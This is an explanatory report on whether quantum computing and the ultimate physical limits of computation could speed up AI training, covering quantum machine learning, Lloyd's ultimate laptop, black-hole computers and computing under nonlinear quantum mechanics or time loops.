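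Such an algorithm has to read the data. Hoefler and colleagues assume that their machine reads a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of a GPU's rate. Loading ten trillion word fragments at 17 bits each would take about two days. That might be acceptable once, but quantum algorithms often need to read the data many times during a run, and a thousand passes would take more than five years. Hoefler and colleagues therefore expect quantum computers to suit problems with little data and a lot of computation, but training a language model requires a lot of both.

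Many proposals assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let the machine consult all the stored data in one combined query. Spiropulu and Neven describe an algorithm that could train certain wide and deep neural networks with QRAM. With n training examples, a network of similar size and t passes through the data, ordinary training takes about t × n² steps. The quantum method would take n steps to load the memory and about t × log n to train. For a trillion examples, it would need roughly a trillion times fewer steps, a larger gain than any constant-factor gain in this report so far. Spiropulu and Neven concede that nobody knows how to build a large, error-corrected QRAM with such fast queries at reasonable cost. The ordinary processors needed to operate one might be able to solve the original problem themselves.

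Assuming that a quantum computer has fast access to data can also make classical algorithms faster. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It relied on a data structure that let a quantum computer quickly prepare the states it needed. In 2018, Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer could use a similar structure to pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to be picked. Because people's tastes follow a few broad patterns, a small sample is enough to make good recommendations. Tang's result eliminated the exponential advantage, and later work did the same for several related quantum machine-learning algorithms. The quantum algorithm may still have a polynomial advantage, since Tang's method has heavy overheads.

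Other researchers have tried to train quantum circuits directly, adjusting the gates like the weights of a neural network. Training uses a slope to determine how to adjust each gate, but for large classes of circuits the slope almost vanishes as qubits are added. In a typical case with n qubits, it shrinks in proportion to 2^(−n/2). Because measurement results are random, detecting a slope that small takes about 2^n repetitions. With 50 qubits and 10,000 repetitions a second, a single adjustment would take more than 3,000 years. Circuits with more structure can avoid this problem, but an ordinary computer can often simulate the circuits that have been proven to avoid it.

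### Exponential advantages in learning

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, propose a way around the loading problem without QRAM, called quantum oracle sketching. The machine reads one data sample at a time, uses it to slightly rotate the amplitude for one item, and then discards it. After enough samples, the rotations add up to the same sign flip that Grover's search uses to mark an item, and the machine can continue with a quantum algorithm.

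Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer can sort data into two classes this way using a number of qubits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. A classical machine that reads the same samples needs memory almost proportional to the number of features. The proof requires no unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers.

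The method's advantage is in memory. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes and fit on any phone. The method would matter only for data too large to store, but it would still have to read all of that data. Reading 10^15 samples at a million a second would take 32 years, while storing 10^15 numbers takes about 4 petabytes, which large data centres already have. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. They hope to shorten the quantum run by doing many of the rotations in parallel.

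The number of samples also grows with the square of the number of times the algorithm queries the data. Grover's search queries a list about √N times, so it would need around N² samples, far more than reading the list once. The method is therefore useful only for algorithms whose advantage is better than quadratic. The data must also meet conditions, such as having few non-zero entries in each row, and the proofs that the problems are hard for classical computers use specially constructed cases. Zhao and colleagues reply that their algorithm works on any data that meet the conditions, so a classical method would have to handle the hard cases too to be equally general.

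*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what the method would need in practice. The samples must stream into the quantum computer while it runs, and its state must survive until the last one arrives. Today's machines usually accept programs that are complete before they run. Markidis prepared the rotations in advance on an ordinary computer and tested the idea on DNA sequences. The results were accurate with relatively few samples, but preparing the rotations in advance gives up the proven memory advantage, and the programs were still too long for current devices. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) applies the same build-up of small rotations to a stricter task, in which the data stream determines when the machine must answer.

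The case for quantum computers is stronger when the data are themselves quantum. Spiropulu and Neven cite a 2022 experiment in which a quantum processor learned properties of quantum states from exponentially fewer examples than any method that measures each state separately. This technique could make future sensors much more informative, but it would not help with text, images or computer code, which reach the machine as ordinary bits.

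### The hopeful case and the indirect route

Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old. They argue that physics decides which operations a machine can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set that physics allows. This supports the idea that a future AI would have access to a quantum computer, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much of the AI's work the quantum computer would do. The AI could send it a few chemistry problems a day and do everything else on conventional chips.

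The optimists have a better argument from the history of machine learning. Experiments showed that neural networks worked long before anyone could explain why, and the same might happen with quantum versions once machines are large enough to test them. The sceptics' calculations cannot exclude this, because they cover only known algorithms. Neven co-wrote the paper by Babbush and colleagues that dismisses quadratic speed-ups on early machines, so the two sides disagree less about present algorithms than about what researchers will find next.

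Quantum computers could most credibly benefit AI indirectly, by helping chemists find better semiconductors or superconductors for new chips. Hoefler and colleagues, who reject most other proposed uses of quantum computers, name chemistry and materials science as the most promising. But quantum computers wouldn't make every question about materials easy. *The vast world of quantum advantage* notes that finding a system's lowest-energy state is believed to be hard in general even for quantum computers, while finding a state that is stable against small changes is easy for them and probably hard for classical computers.

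Quantum simulations could also supply training data. Chemists already train neural networks on calculations of molecules, and the networks inherit the errors in those calculations, which are worst when electrons strongly influence one another. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using quantum computers to simulate those cases, the shapes of proteins that are hard to study in the laboratory, and the hot, dense matter in fusion experiments. At first, there would be few examples. If one accurate simulation took a day, a machine would produce 365 a year, so they would be most useful for correcting a model already trained on millions of less demanding calculations. This would improve the model of chemistry but would not increase the computing power available for training other kinds of AI.

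## The highest computing speed known physics allows

The limits described so far apply to particular kinds of hardware, but quantum mechanics also limits the speed of any computer according to its energy. Seth Lloyd used this relation in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) to calculate that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop, could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. He did not propose a way to build such a machine, and he warned that engineers might never reach the limit.

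### Why faster steps need more energy

A quantum state with one definite energy never turns into a different state. Only its phase changes, the angle of its complex amplitude, and no measurement can detect that. To flip from 0 to 1, a qubit must be in a combination of at least two energies. Suppose they are 0 and 2E, so that the average is E. The two phases drift apart at 2E/ħ radians per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. After half a turn, amplitudes that used to add now cancel, and the 0 has become a 1. The flip takes

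Δt = πħ / 2E

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in the 1990s that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant. With one electronvolt, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, a bit can flip at most about 10^15 times a second.

All the gates in a computer together can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is now the total energy. Dividing the energy among more gates makes each one proportionally slower, so the maximum is the same for parallel and serial machines. Each joule allows 6 × 10^33 operations per second. One kilogram converted wholly to energy gives mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

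The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up, because a gate can in principle return the energy after each step. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the gigawatt comparison, which depends on how much energy a machine turns into heat.

Quantum computers that store bits on atomic nuclei already flip them as fast as the theorem allows for the energy they use. They are slow because that energy is tiny. Nearly all the rest of the computer's energy is in the mass of its particles.

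The ultimate laptop is 7 × 10^31 times as fast as the gates of a Blackwell Ultra GPU at the switching rate estimated earlier, assuming that the GPU, its board and its memory together weigh one kilogram. If computing speed doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 210 years. Lloyd made a similar extrapolation from the laptops of 2000 and got 250 years, but he thought it highly unlikely that progress could continue for that long.

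### Bremermann's earlier limit

Four decades earlier, the mathematician Hans Bremermann had reached a similar figure. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 2 × 10^50 per kilogram. He reasoned that a computer has to measure the signals it receives, and that the uncertainty principle requires an energy of at least h/Δt to tell two signals apart in a time Δt, where h is Planck's constant. A machine of mass m can then process at most mc²/h bits per second. Lloyd's limit is exactly four times mc²/h, and Bremermann's published figure is slightly higher than mc²/h because he rounded up.

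Critics objected that the uncertainty principle does not limit how quickly one can measure energy. The Margolus–Levitin theorem avoids this objection because it limits how quickly a state can change, not how quickly its energy can be measured.

Bremermann wanted to show that speed alone would not solve the hard search problems of early AI. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits, but chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. In the brute-force example at the start of this report, 10^93 checks would cover every combination of only about 309 yes-or-no choices, compared with 98 for a year of computing on one gigawatt at today's rate.

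### A billion-degree plasma

Besides the limit that energy sets on speed, entropy limits how much memory a computer can have. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits, so the ultimate laptop's memory depends on how many states are possible for the energy of a kilogram of matter confined to a litre. Lloyd estimated the number by treating all the energy as light. The light would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, and its entropy corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would change the estimate only slightly, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold.

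To use its full memory, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into a plasma like a small piece of the Big Bang. The radiation would push outwards with a pressure of about 3 × 10^14 atmospheres, which no known material could contain. Lloyd assumes complete control over this plasma, which he concedes is impossible in practice.

Errors are a second problem, because the laptop must correct them and each correction sends entropy out through its surface. A one-litre cube at 590 million kelvin can radiate at most 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so no more than about one operation in ten billion can go wrong. At that error rate, the laptop would emit 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need its entire mass-energy replaced about every 0.2 nanoseconds.

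The tolerable error rate is probably even lower. Lloyd counts one bit of entropy per error, but Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that an error with probability ε adds about ε log(1/ε) bits, because no one can predict which operations will fail. That reduces the limit to about three errors in a trillion operations.

The laptop's heat output allows the gigawatt comparison after all. At its maximum error rate, the laptop performs 1.3 × 10^24 logic operations per joule. If each floating-point operation takes 500 logic operations, as assumed for ordinary chips, one gigawatt would support 2.7 × 10^30 FLOP/s. That is 270 million times today's figure, but less than the 5 × 10^31 estimated earlier for mechanical computers made of molecules. The laptop is faster than those computers but less efficient, because erasing a bit at 590 million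 kelvin releases two million times as much heat as at room temperature.

### One bit on every atom

Lloyd also considered a machine that keeps its matter intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit and the bits interacted through electric and magnetic forces, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, the rate that one electronvolt of energy allows. The total would be 10^40 operations a second, 10^21 times the rate of the Blackwell Ultra.

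Even this machine would overheat unless it almost never made mistakes. If it ran at room temperature and made one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would release about 100 gigawatts of heat from a single kilogram. To keep the heat to one kilowatt, it could make no more than about one error in every 10^18 operations. By comparison, an operation between two error-corrected qubits on Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer fails about once in every 14,000 attempts.

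Getting data in and out would also be slow. Reading a memory of 10^23 bits through one channel at 10^12 bits per second would take more than 3,000 years, so such a computer would need an enormous number of parallel connections.

### Signals that take too long to arrive

Light takes 0.3 nanoseconds to cross the ultimate laptop, and in that time each of its bits can flip about ten billion times. Its parts must therefore work almost independently, receiving signals from the other side only occasionally.

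This matters for AI because training happens in sequence. If training takes a million successive updates and each one needs results from the whole machine, a run the size of Grok 4's would take the laptop at least 0.3 milliseconds. That is about 10^18 times as long as the 5 × 10^-22 seconds it would take by operation count alone.

Bremermann's paper includes an early limit on serial speed, from the mathematician W. W. Bledsoe. In a computer made of matter no more than 20 times as dense as water, fetching a bit from memory takes at least 10^-20 seconds. A program whose steps must happen one after another could then run at most 10^20 steps per second, which is 20 billion times the clock rate of a 5-gigahertz processor. This gain is far smaller than the factor of 10^31 or more that Lloyd's limit allows in total operations.

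### Gravity, memory and black holes

Signals take less time to cross a smaller computer, but gravity limits how small it can be. A one-kilogram computer would become a black hole if its radius fell to 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton.

Shrinking a computer also reduces the amount of memory it can hold. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that the entropy of a system with energy E and radius R cannot exceed 2πkRE/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For one kilogram in a litre, this Bekenstein bound allows about 10^42 bits, far more than the 10^31 that hot radiation can hold. For a given energy, the bound falls in proportion to the radius, and a black hole reaches it. One kilogram compressed into a black hole can store only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5 petabytes.

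| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits of memory | Flips per bit while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 | about 300,000 |
| Radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | about 10^10 |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | less than 1 |

A black hole would be a completely serial computer, because a signal can travel round it in less time than a bit takes to flip. To use it, someone would have to encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole, then decode the answer from the radiation it gives off as it evaporates. This would work only if the information survives evaporation, which many physicists believe but no experiment has tested. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds and perform at most 10^32 logical operations. That is enough for about 400 training runs of Grok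 4's size, if they fit in 5 petabytes and the results can be recovered from the radiation, which would be released in an explosion of about 20 megatons.

Relativity offers one apparent way round these speed limits. Time runs more slowly close to a heavy object, so a user who waited there would see a distant computer run faster. Borsten and Kim (2026) argue in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that this method also has a limit. If the user and the computer can withstand energies up to E, the speed-up can grow by a factor of e (2.718) at most about E/ħ times per second. This limit keeps the gain finite but is extremely loose, since one electronvolt already allows 1.5 × 10^15 such increases per second.

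### Does energy really limit computation?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can change to a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. Lloyd and many others assume that each logical operation needs one such change. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that this assumption is false.

Jordan's design builds on a computer that Richard Feynman described in the 1980s, in which a marker moves along a row of positions and each move forward applies one gate of the program. For a program of G gates, Jordan spreads the marker into a wave about G positions wide and adds about G blank steps at each end of the program. The wave starts on the first set of blanks, travels through the program and finishes on the second set.

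The wave is so wide that it overlaps heavily with its own earlier positions, so it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states during the whole run, whether the program has a thousand gates or a billion. Nobody could say exactly when each gate acts, but the gates still act in the right order. The number of gates per second for a given amount of energy grows in proportion to G, so it has no upper limit.

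The design needs roughly one extra qubit for every gate, or fewer if more qubits interact at once. Nobody knows whether it could tolerate noise, or whether it could reach unlimited speed at a fixed energy without increasingly strong forces between the qubits.

Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. He argues that the limit must come from additional facts, such as how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals can travel. In ordinary matter, atoms are about 10^-10 metres apart, a distance light crosses in 3 × 10^-19 seconds. If atoms can interact no faster than this, a kilogram of them could perform at most about 3 × 10^43 operations a second. Removing the energy limit would therefore raise Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter by a factor of only a few thousand. Lloyd's 5 × 10^50 operations a second is a good guide to what a kilogram of energy might do, but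 it is not a proven maximum.

### How little the ultimate limits tell engineers

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, makes the more practical objection that limits like Lloyd's are "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". At the time, the chip industry expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end within 10 to 20 years, mainly because of engineering problems and cost, while estimates based on fundamental physics allowed it to continue for centuries.

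Tighter limits can also mislead, because engineers may get around them. The standard theory of lenses implied that 193-nanometre light could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used this light to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation, by distorting the printing masks to compensate for the blur.

Markov thinks limits on space and time are more useful than limits on energy. His main example is a 1988 result by David Fisher about spreading one long calculation over many processors. In t steps, a signal can reach only about t³ processors in three-dimensional space, and each can do at most t steps of work. Together they can do at most about t⁴ steps, so a calculation that would take one processor T steps takes at least the fourth root of T steps, however many processors there are. On a flat chip, it takes at least the cube root.

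| Total steps | Minimum time, flat layout | Minimum time, three-dimensional layout |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 800 million steps | 5 million steps |

Even Fisher's limit does little to constrain AI training. At one nanosecond per step, a flat machine with enough processors could finish Grok 4's training run in less than a second. The cost of the processors and the power to run them prevents this, so the few-hundredfold improvement that Ho and colleagues calculate for silicon is a much better guide to the next few decades than any limit derived from mc².

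### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so a machine in colder surroundings can erase more bits with the same energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) applies this to the far future. The expansion of the universe will cool empty space from about 3 kelvin now to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. At that temperature, the mass-energy of the Earth would be enough to erase more bits than the mass-energy of the observable universe could now.

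They propose this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. If advanced civilisations want to compute as much as possible, they may have gathered resources and become dormant until the universe is colder. Reversible computing would not remove the reason to wait, because correcting errors still means erasing bits.

Computing in the cold is slow because the heat a surface can radiate falls with the fourth power of its temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation 50 million parsecs (160 million light years) in radius could use only one watt while staying at 3 × 10^-11 kelvin. The same rule makes cold computing unattractive in space today. A one-gigawatt machine radiating at 300 kelvin needs about 2 square kilometres of radiator. At 10 kelvin it could erase 30 times as many bits with the same power, but its radiator would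 have to be about the size of Alaska.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting gains nothing until a civilisation has used up all the matter it can reach. They argue that computers consume negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is the difference between the maximum entropy a system could have and the entropy it has, and one bit of it can erase one bit of information at any temperature.

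For example, an engine running on the heat that flows from a kilogram of water at 350 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the water. By the time both kilograms are at 325 kelvin, they can have absorbed the entropy of about 2.6 × 10^24 erased bits. None of that entropy goes into space, so the number of bits doesn't depend on how cold space is or when they are erased.

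The disagreement is over where the entropy can go. Sandberg and colleagues recognise that erasure could use up something other than energy, but they assume that creating such a store of order would usually take work. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe is full of these stores, since stars, planets and gas are all far from equilibrium with one another. They agree that waiting would help once everything within reach had settled at a single temperature. Even then, a civilisation could delay the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large box and using it as another reservoir, for as long as it could find matter to build the walls.

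## Computers that would need new laws of physics

Every machine described so far obeys quantum mechanics and relativity as physicists now understand them. These theories allow computers far faster than silicon ones, but hard search problems would stay hard, because even the best quantum search only reduces N steps to about √N. Small changes to the theories would remove this limit. No experiment has found such a change, but theorists have worked out how much computing power several of them would give.

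### What physical devices can solve

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised ordinary computer, can solve every problem that some step-by-step procedure can solve. A stronger version is about efficiency. An efficient method takes polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows as a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2^n. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

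The stronger thesis originally held that an ordinary computer can efficiently solve any problem that any physical device can. *The Quantum-Extended Church-Turing Thesis in Quantum Field Theory* (2023) explains that Shor's quantum factoring algorithm undermined this claim. Researchers revised the thesis to say that a quantum computer can efficiently solve any problem that any physical device can.

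The claim that quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical process cannot be proved mathematically, because it is about what nature allows. The main evidence for it is that attempts to find a counterexample have failed. Bao, Bouland and Jordan point out in *Grover search and the no-signaling principle* (2015) that quantum circuits can efficiently simulate many systems of interacting particles, as well as collisions in relativistic quantum field theory. Machines built from these processes would therefore be at most modestly faster than a quantum computer.

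Finding the shortest network that connects a set of points is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Using copper rods as the points, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested a popular claim that soap film between two glass plates finds this network at once, because the film settles where its energy is lowest. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* reports that the film usually found the shortest network for three or four rods but often failed with more. Dipping the same rods twice could produce two different networks.

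### Four classes of problem

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory they need. One short formula can illustrate four of them:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR NOT x₂)

Each x is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), so there are eight possible sets of values.

| Class | What it contains | Question about the formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Do the values 1, 0, 0 make it true? | Yes |
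| NP | Problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time | Does any set of values make it true? | Yes |
| PP | Problems that ask whether at least half of all candidates pass a quick check | Do at least half of the eight sets make it true? | Yes, exactly four do |
| PSPACE | Problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes | Is there an x₁ such that, whatever x₂ is, some x₃ makes it true? | Yes, x₁ = 1 |

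A formula with three variables is easy, but one with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible sets of values. The PSPACE question is like asking whether the first player can force a win in a game where x₁ and x₃ are her moves and x₂ is her opponent's.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. A quantum computer can efficiently solve every problem in P, and every problem it can solve efficiently is in PP. Most researchers expect that it cannot efficiently solve NP-complete problems. Nobody has proved that P differs even from PSPACE, so a purely mathematical discovery could still let a laptop efficiently solve the problems in all four classes.

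### A small departure from linearity

The proof that quantum search needs about √N steps depends on the linearity of quantum mechanics. Abrams and Lloyd, in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems* (1998), showed what could happen without it. (Lloyd is the physicist who later described the ultimate laptop.)

Their first algorithm looks for a solution made up of n yes-or-no choices. The computer prepares an equal combination of all 2^n candidates, checks them all in one operation and records the results in an extra qubit. It then reverses the preparation and measures the first n qubits. At least a quarter of the time, they are all 0, which leaves the extra qubit with amplitudes for 0 and 1 in the ratio 2^n − s to s, where s is the number of solutions.

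The extra qubit is exactly 0 if there is no solution. If there is one solution and n is 100, the qubit's amplitude for 1 is about 8 × 10^-31, so a measurement would reveal the difference only about once in 10^60 runs. Linear operations cannot make this difference larger, because they preserve the angle between two states.

A nonlinear operation can increase that angle. The possible states of a qubit correspond to points on a sphere, and every linear operation rotates the sphere rigidly. In a nonlinear theory that Steven Weinberg proposed in 1989, the speed of rotation can depend on latitude, which twists the sphere and moves some neighbouring points apart. If each twist doubles the distance between two states, about 100 twists separate states that began 2^-100 apart.

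The same method can count the solutions by comparing s with a series of guesses. Aaronson goes further and shows that an error-free computer with every possible nonlinear gate could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Bao and colleagues prove that any nonlinear change in a qubit's state is enough to solve NP-complete problems efficiently, as long as the change varies smoothly with the state.

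### How the size of the gain depends on the details

Childs and Young (2015), in *Optimal state discrimination and unstructured search in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, calculate the exact separation time for one kind of nonlinearity. If g is its strength, expressed as a rate, and two states are initially an angle α apart on the sphere, the fastest procedure makes them fully distinguishable in

t = (2/g) ln cot(α/4)

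For two states whose amplitudes differ by 2^-n, α is about 2 × 2^-n and t is about 1.4(n + 1)/g, so a hundred choices take about 140/g and each further choice adds only 1.4/g.

The result depends heavily on the method and the nonlinearity. Meyer and Wong had proposed a method for the same equation that takes about N^(1/4) steps for N candidates. Childs and Young also describe a nonlinearity that acts so strongly on small differences that any two states separate within a fixed time, however close they start.

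| Method | Growth with N candidates | Value for 100 choices (N = 2^100) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every candidate | N | 10^30 |
| Quantum search | √N | 10^15 |
| Meyer and Wong's method | N^(1/4) | 3 × 10^7 |
| Childs and Young's method | log N | 100 |
| Stronger response to small differences | constant | 1 |

These figures leave out constant factors, including the strength of the nonlinearity.

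Laboratories already use the equation that Childs and Young study to describe clouds of ultracold atoms that share a single quantum state. But the equation only approximates the linear behaviour of many atoms, and Childs and Young show that the approximation must fail after a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of atoms, divided by g. Separating the states for 100 choices would therefore require an exponentially large cloud, which removes the apparent shortcut.

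### What experiments still allow

Any departure from linearity in quantum mechanics must be very weak, or experiments would probably have found it. In *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2024), Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues tested a theory in which the electromagnetic force on a particle depends slightly on the average field over the whole quantum state. In this theory, different outcomes of a measurement can still influence each other afterward. The parameter ε is the strength of this influence relative to the ordinary force.

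The experiment used random bits from measurements of a qubit. When a bit was 1, a computer turned on a strong radio source. When it was 0, the source stayed off and the researchers used a detector cooled to 1.9 kelvin to look for the signal from the other outcome. They processed 66 bits, of which 25 came from an ordinary random-number program for comparison, and detected no excess power. They concluded that ε is at most about 1.15 × 10^-12, with 90% confidence. Two years earlier, *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry* (2022) had used a trapped ion to lower the limit from about 10^-2 to 5.4 × 10^-12.

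These limits do not rule out a useful computer. Since ε is a ratio and g is a rate, converting one to the other requires an assumption about how fast the ordinary force changes a qubit. If that force turns the state by a billion radians per second, the experimental limit allows g to be up to 0.00115 per second. By Childs and Young's formula, the states for 100 choices would then separate in 34 hours. This is only a rough guide, because the formula comes from a different model.

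A gigawatt of today's chips, making 10^22 checks per second, would need four years to try all the combinations of 100 choices. With 200 choices, the chips would need about 5 × 10^30 years, and the nonlinear computer would need 2.8 days. The comparison slightly favours the nonlinear computer because each run shows only whether a solution exists. Finding the solution to the 100-choice problem by fixing one choice at a time would take up to 100 runs, or about ten weeks.

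The theory behind the experiment is disputed. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) finds that the theory fails a mathematical condition for consistency with relativity. *Redshifting the Cosmological Constant in Unimodular Gravity via Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) argues that a strong nonlinearity could escape detection if our laboratories occupy only a tiny part of the universe's total quantum state. But any computer we built would be in the same part, so the effect would also be too weak for the computer to use.

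### Errors grow as fast as answers

An operation that enlarges a difference of 2^-100 also enlarges errors of that size. Quantinuum's Helios has an error rate of about one in 14,000 operations. If that rate came from a slight misrotation of the state in every operation, the angle would be about 0.0085 radians. Seven doublings would enlarge it to about one radian, but the signal needs about 100 doublings. The method therefore needs gates accurate to about 30 decimal places, and no physical device comes close to that.

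Abrams and Lloyd recognised this problem and proposed a second algorithm. It groups the candidates into pairs that differ only in their first bit. If either member of a pair is a solution, a nonlinear gate marks both. The computer repeats this for each of the other bits, doubling the number of marked candidates each time, and after 100 rounds all of them are marked. The gate compares only states that differ clearly, so it shouldn't need such extreme precision.

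Aaronson is not convinced that the gate Abrams and Lloyd describe could be made reliable. They specify what it does to a few ideal states, but it might greatly enlarge errors in states that differ slightly from these, and he could not see how to build a reliable version from Weinberg's theory. The usual methods of quantum error correction do not resolve this doubt, because they assume that quantum mechanics is linear. It is not known whether a noisy nonlinear computer could solve NP-complete problems, and the answer may depend on which nonlinear gates were physically possible. Abrams and Lloyd think that quantum mechanics is probably exactly linear.

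### Choosing the result of a measurement

Another hypothetical power is postselection, the ability to force a measurement to give a chosen result. A computer could guess a solution at random, check it, and force the check to succeed. Experimenters already imitate postselection by discarding unwanted runs, as IBM did with its 70 logical qubits. But a random guess at 100 yes-or-no choices is right only about once in 10^30 runs, so discarding the rest saves no work. True postselection would require a new law of physics that produces the rare result on the first attempt.

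Aaronson proves in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PP. Besides finding a solution, it could tell whether at least half of all candidates are solutions. If s of the 2^n candidates are solutions, the machine prepares a qubit with an amplitude proportional to 2^n − 2s, which is positive if fewer than half are solutions and negative if more than half are. This amplitude may be far too small to detect, but postselection can enlarge it until a measurement reveals its sign.

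According to *Is Quantum Mechanics An Island In Theoryspace?*, two other changes would give the same power. One is to allow linear gates that stretch states as well as rotate them. The other is to change the rule that the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude. If the exponent were 2 + δ instead of 2, the computer would need about 1/δ times as many resources. An exponent of 2.001 would therefore multiply the resources needed by about a thousand, but the total would still be polynomial in the size of the problem.

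### Loops in time

General relativity has solutions that contain closed timelike curves, which are paths through space and time that return to their own past. David Deutsch proposed in 1991 that paradoxes are avoided on such a path because the state at the end of the loop must be the same as the state at the beginning. Suppose a man goes back in time and kills his grandfather if and only if he was born. The consistent solution is that he was born with probability one half. He then kills his grandfather with probability one half, which again gives a probability of one half that he was born.

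A computer could use this rule to find a solution without trying the candidates one by one. It numbers the candidates and sends one number round the loop. If that candidate is a solution, the computer leaves the number unchanged. Otherwise it adds one, returning to zero after the last candidate. With four candidates, numbered 0 to 3, and the only solution at 2, 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, 3 becomes 0, and 2 stays at 2. Repeating this step would move any probability on the wrong candidates to 2, where it would stay, so the only state that reproduces itself is 2 with certainty. Because the state in the loop must reproduce itself, the computer would get the solution after performing the step only once.

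A larger loop can hold the complete state of a long calculation and the answer it will eventually give. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps without repeating a state, and the consistency rule would give the result without the computer running those steps one by one. A computer with such a loop could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) proves that even a quantum computer with a loop could solve no problems outside PSPACE.

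Noise would be less of a problem than in a nonlinear computer. Bacon, in *Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves*, uses a simpler loop that changes a bit's probability p of being 1 to 2p(1 − p). A probability of zero stays at zero, but a very small one doubles with each use, so one that starts at 2^-100 reaches about one half after roughly 100 uses. Bacon also shows how to protect this method with standard error correction. The loop provides the nonlinearity, so the computer doesn't need unreliable nonlinear gates.

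A rival model of time travel treats the loop as a postselected form of teleportation. Only histories that don't contradict themselves can occur, so the computer gains only the power of postselection. Aaronson's result limits that power to the complexity class PP, which most researchers expect to be smaller than PSPACE. A time machine's computing power would therefore depend on which consistency rule holds.

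### Running a program for ever

The most extreme proposals would solve the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can always answer it. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show that, but a program that is still running after a million years might stop later or might run forever.

In 1994, Mark Hogarth described how an observer in a curved spacetime could find out whether a program ever stops, and *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* explains the method clearly. The computer travels along a path on which time never ends, and sends a signal if its program stops. The observer follows another path and, after a finite time, reaches a point where the computer's entire infinite path lies in the past. If no signal has arrived by then, the program never stops.

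*Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, by Gábor Etesi and István Németi, describes how this could happen with a rotating black hole. The computer orbits outside while the observer falls in, crosses the outer horizon and reaches the inner one. The program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and send a signal if it found one. If the observer received no signal, that would prove there isn't one. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that tidal forces would be negligible in a slowly rotating black hole, so the observer could survive the fall. However, the observer could not bring the answer back out, so it would be useless to an AI developer on Earth.

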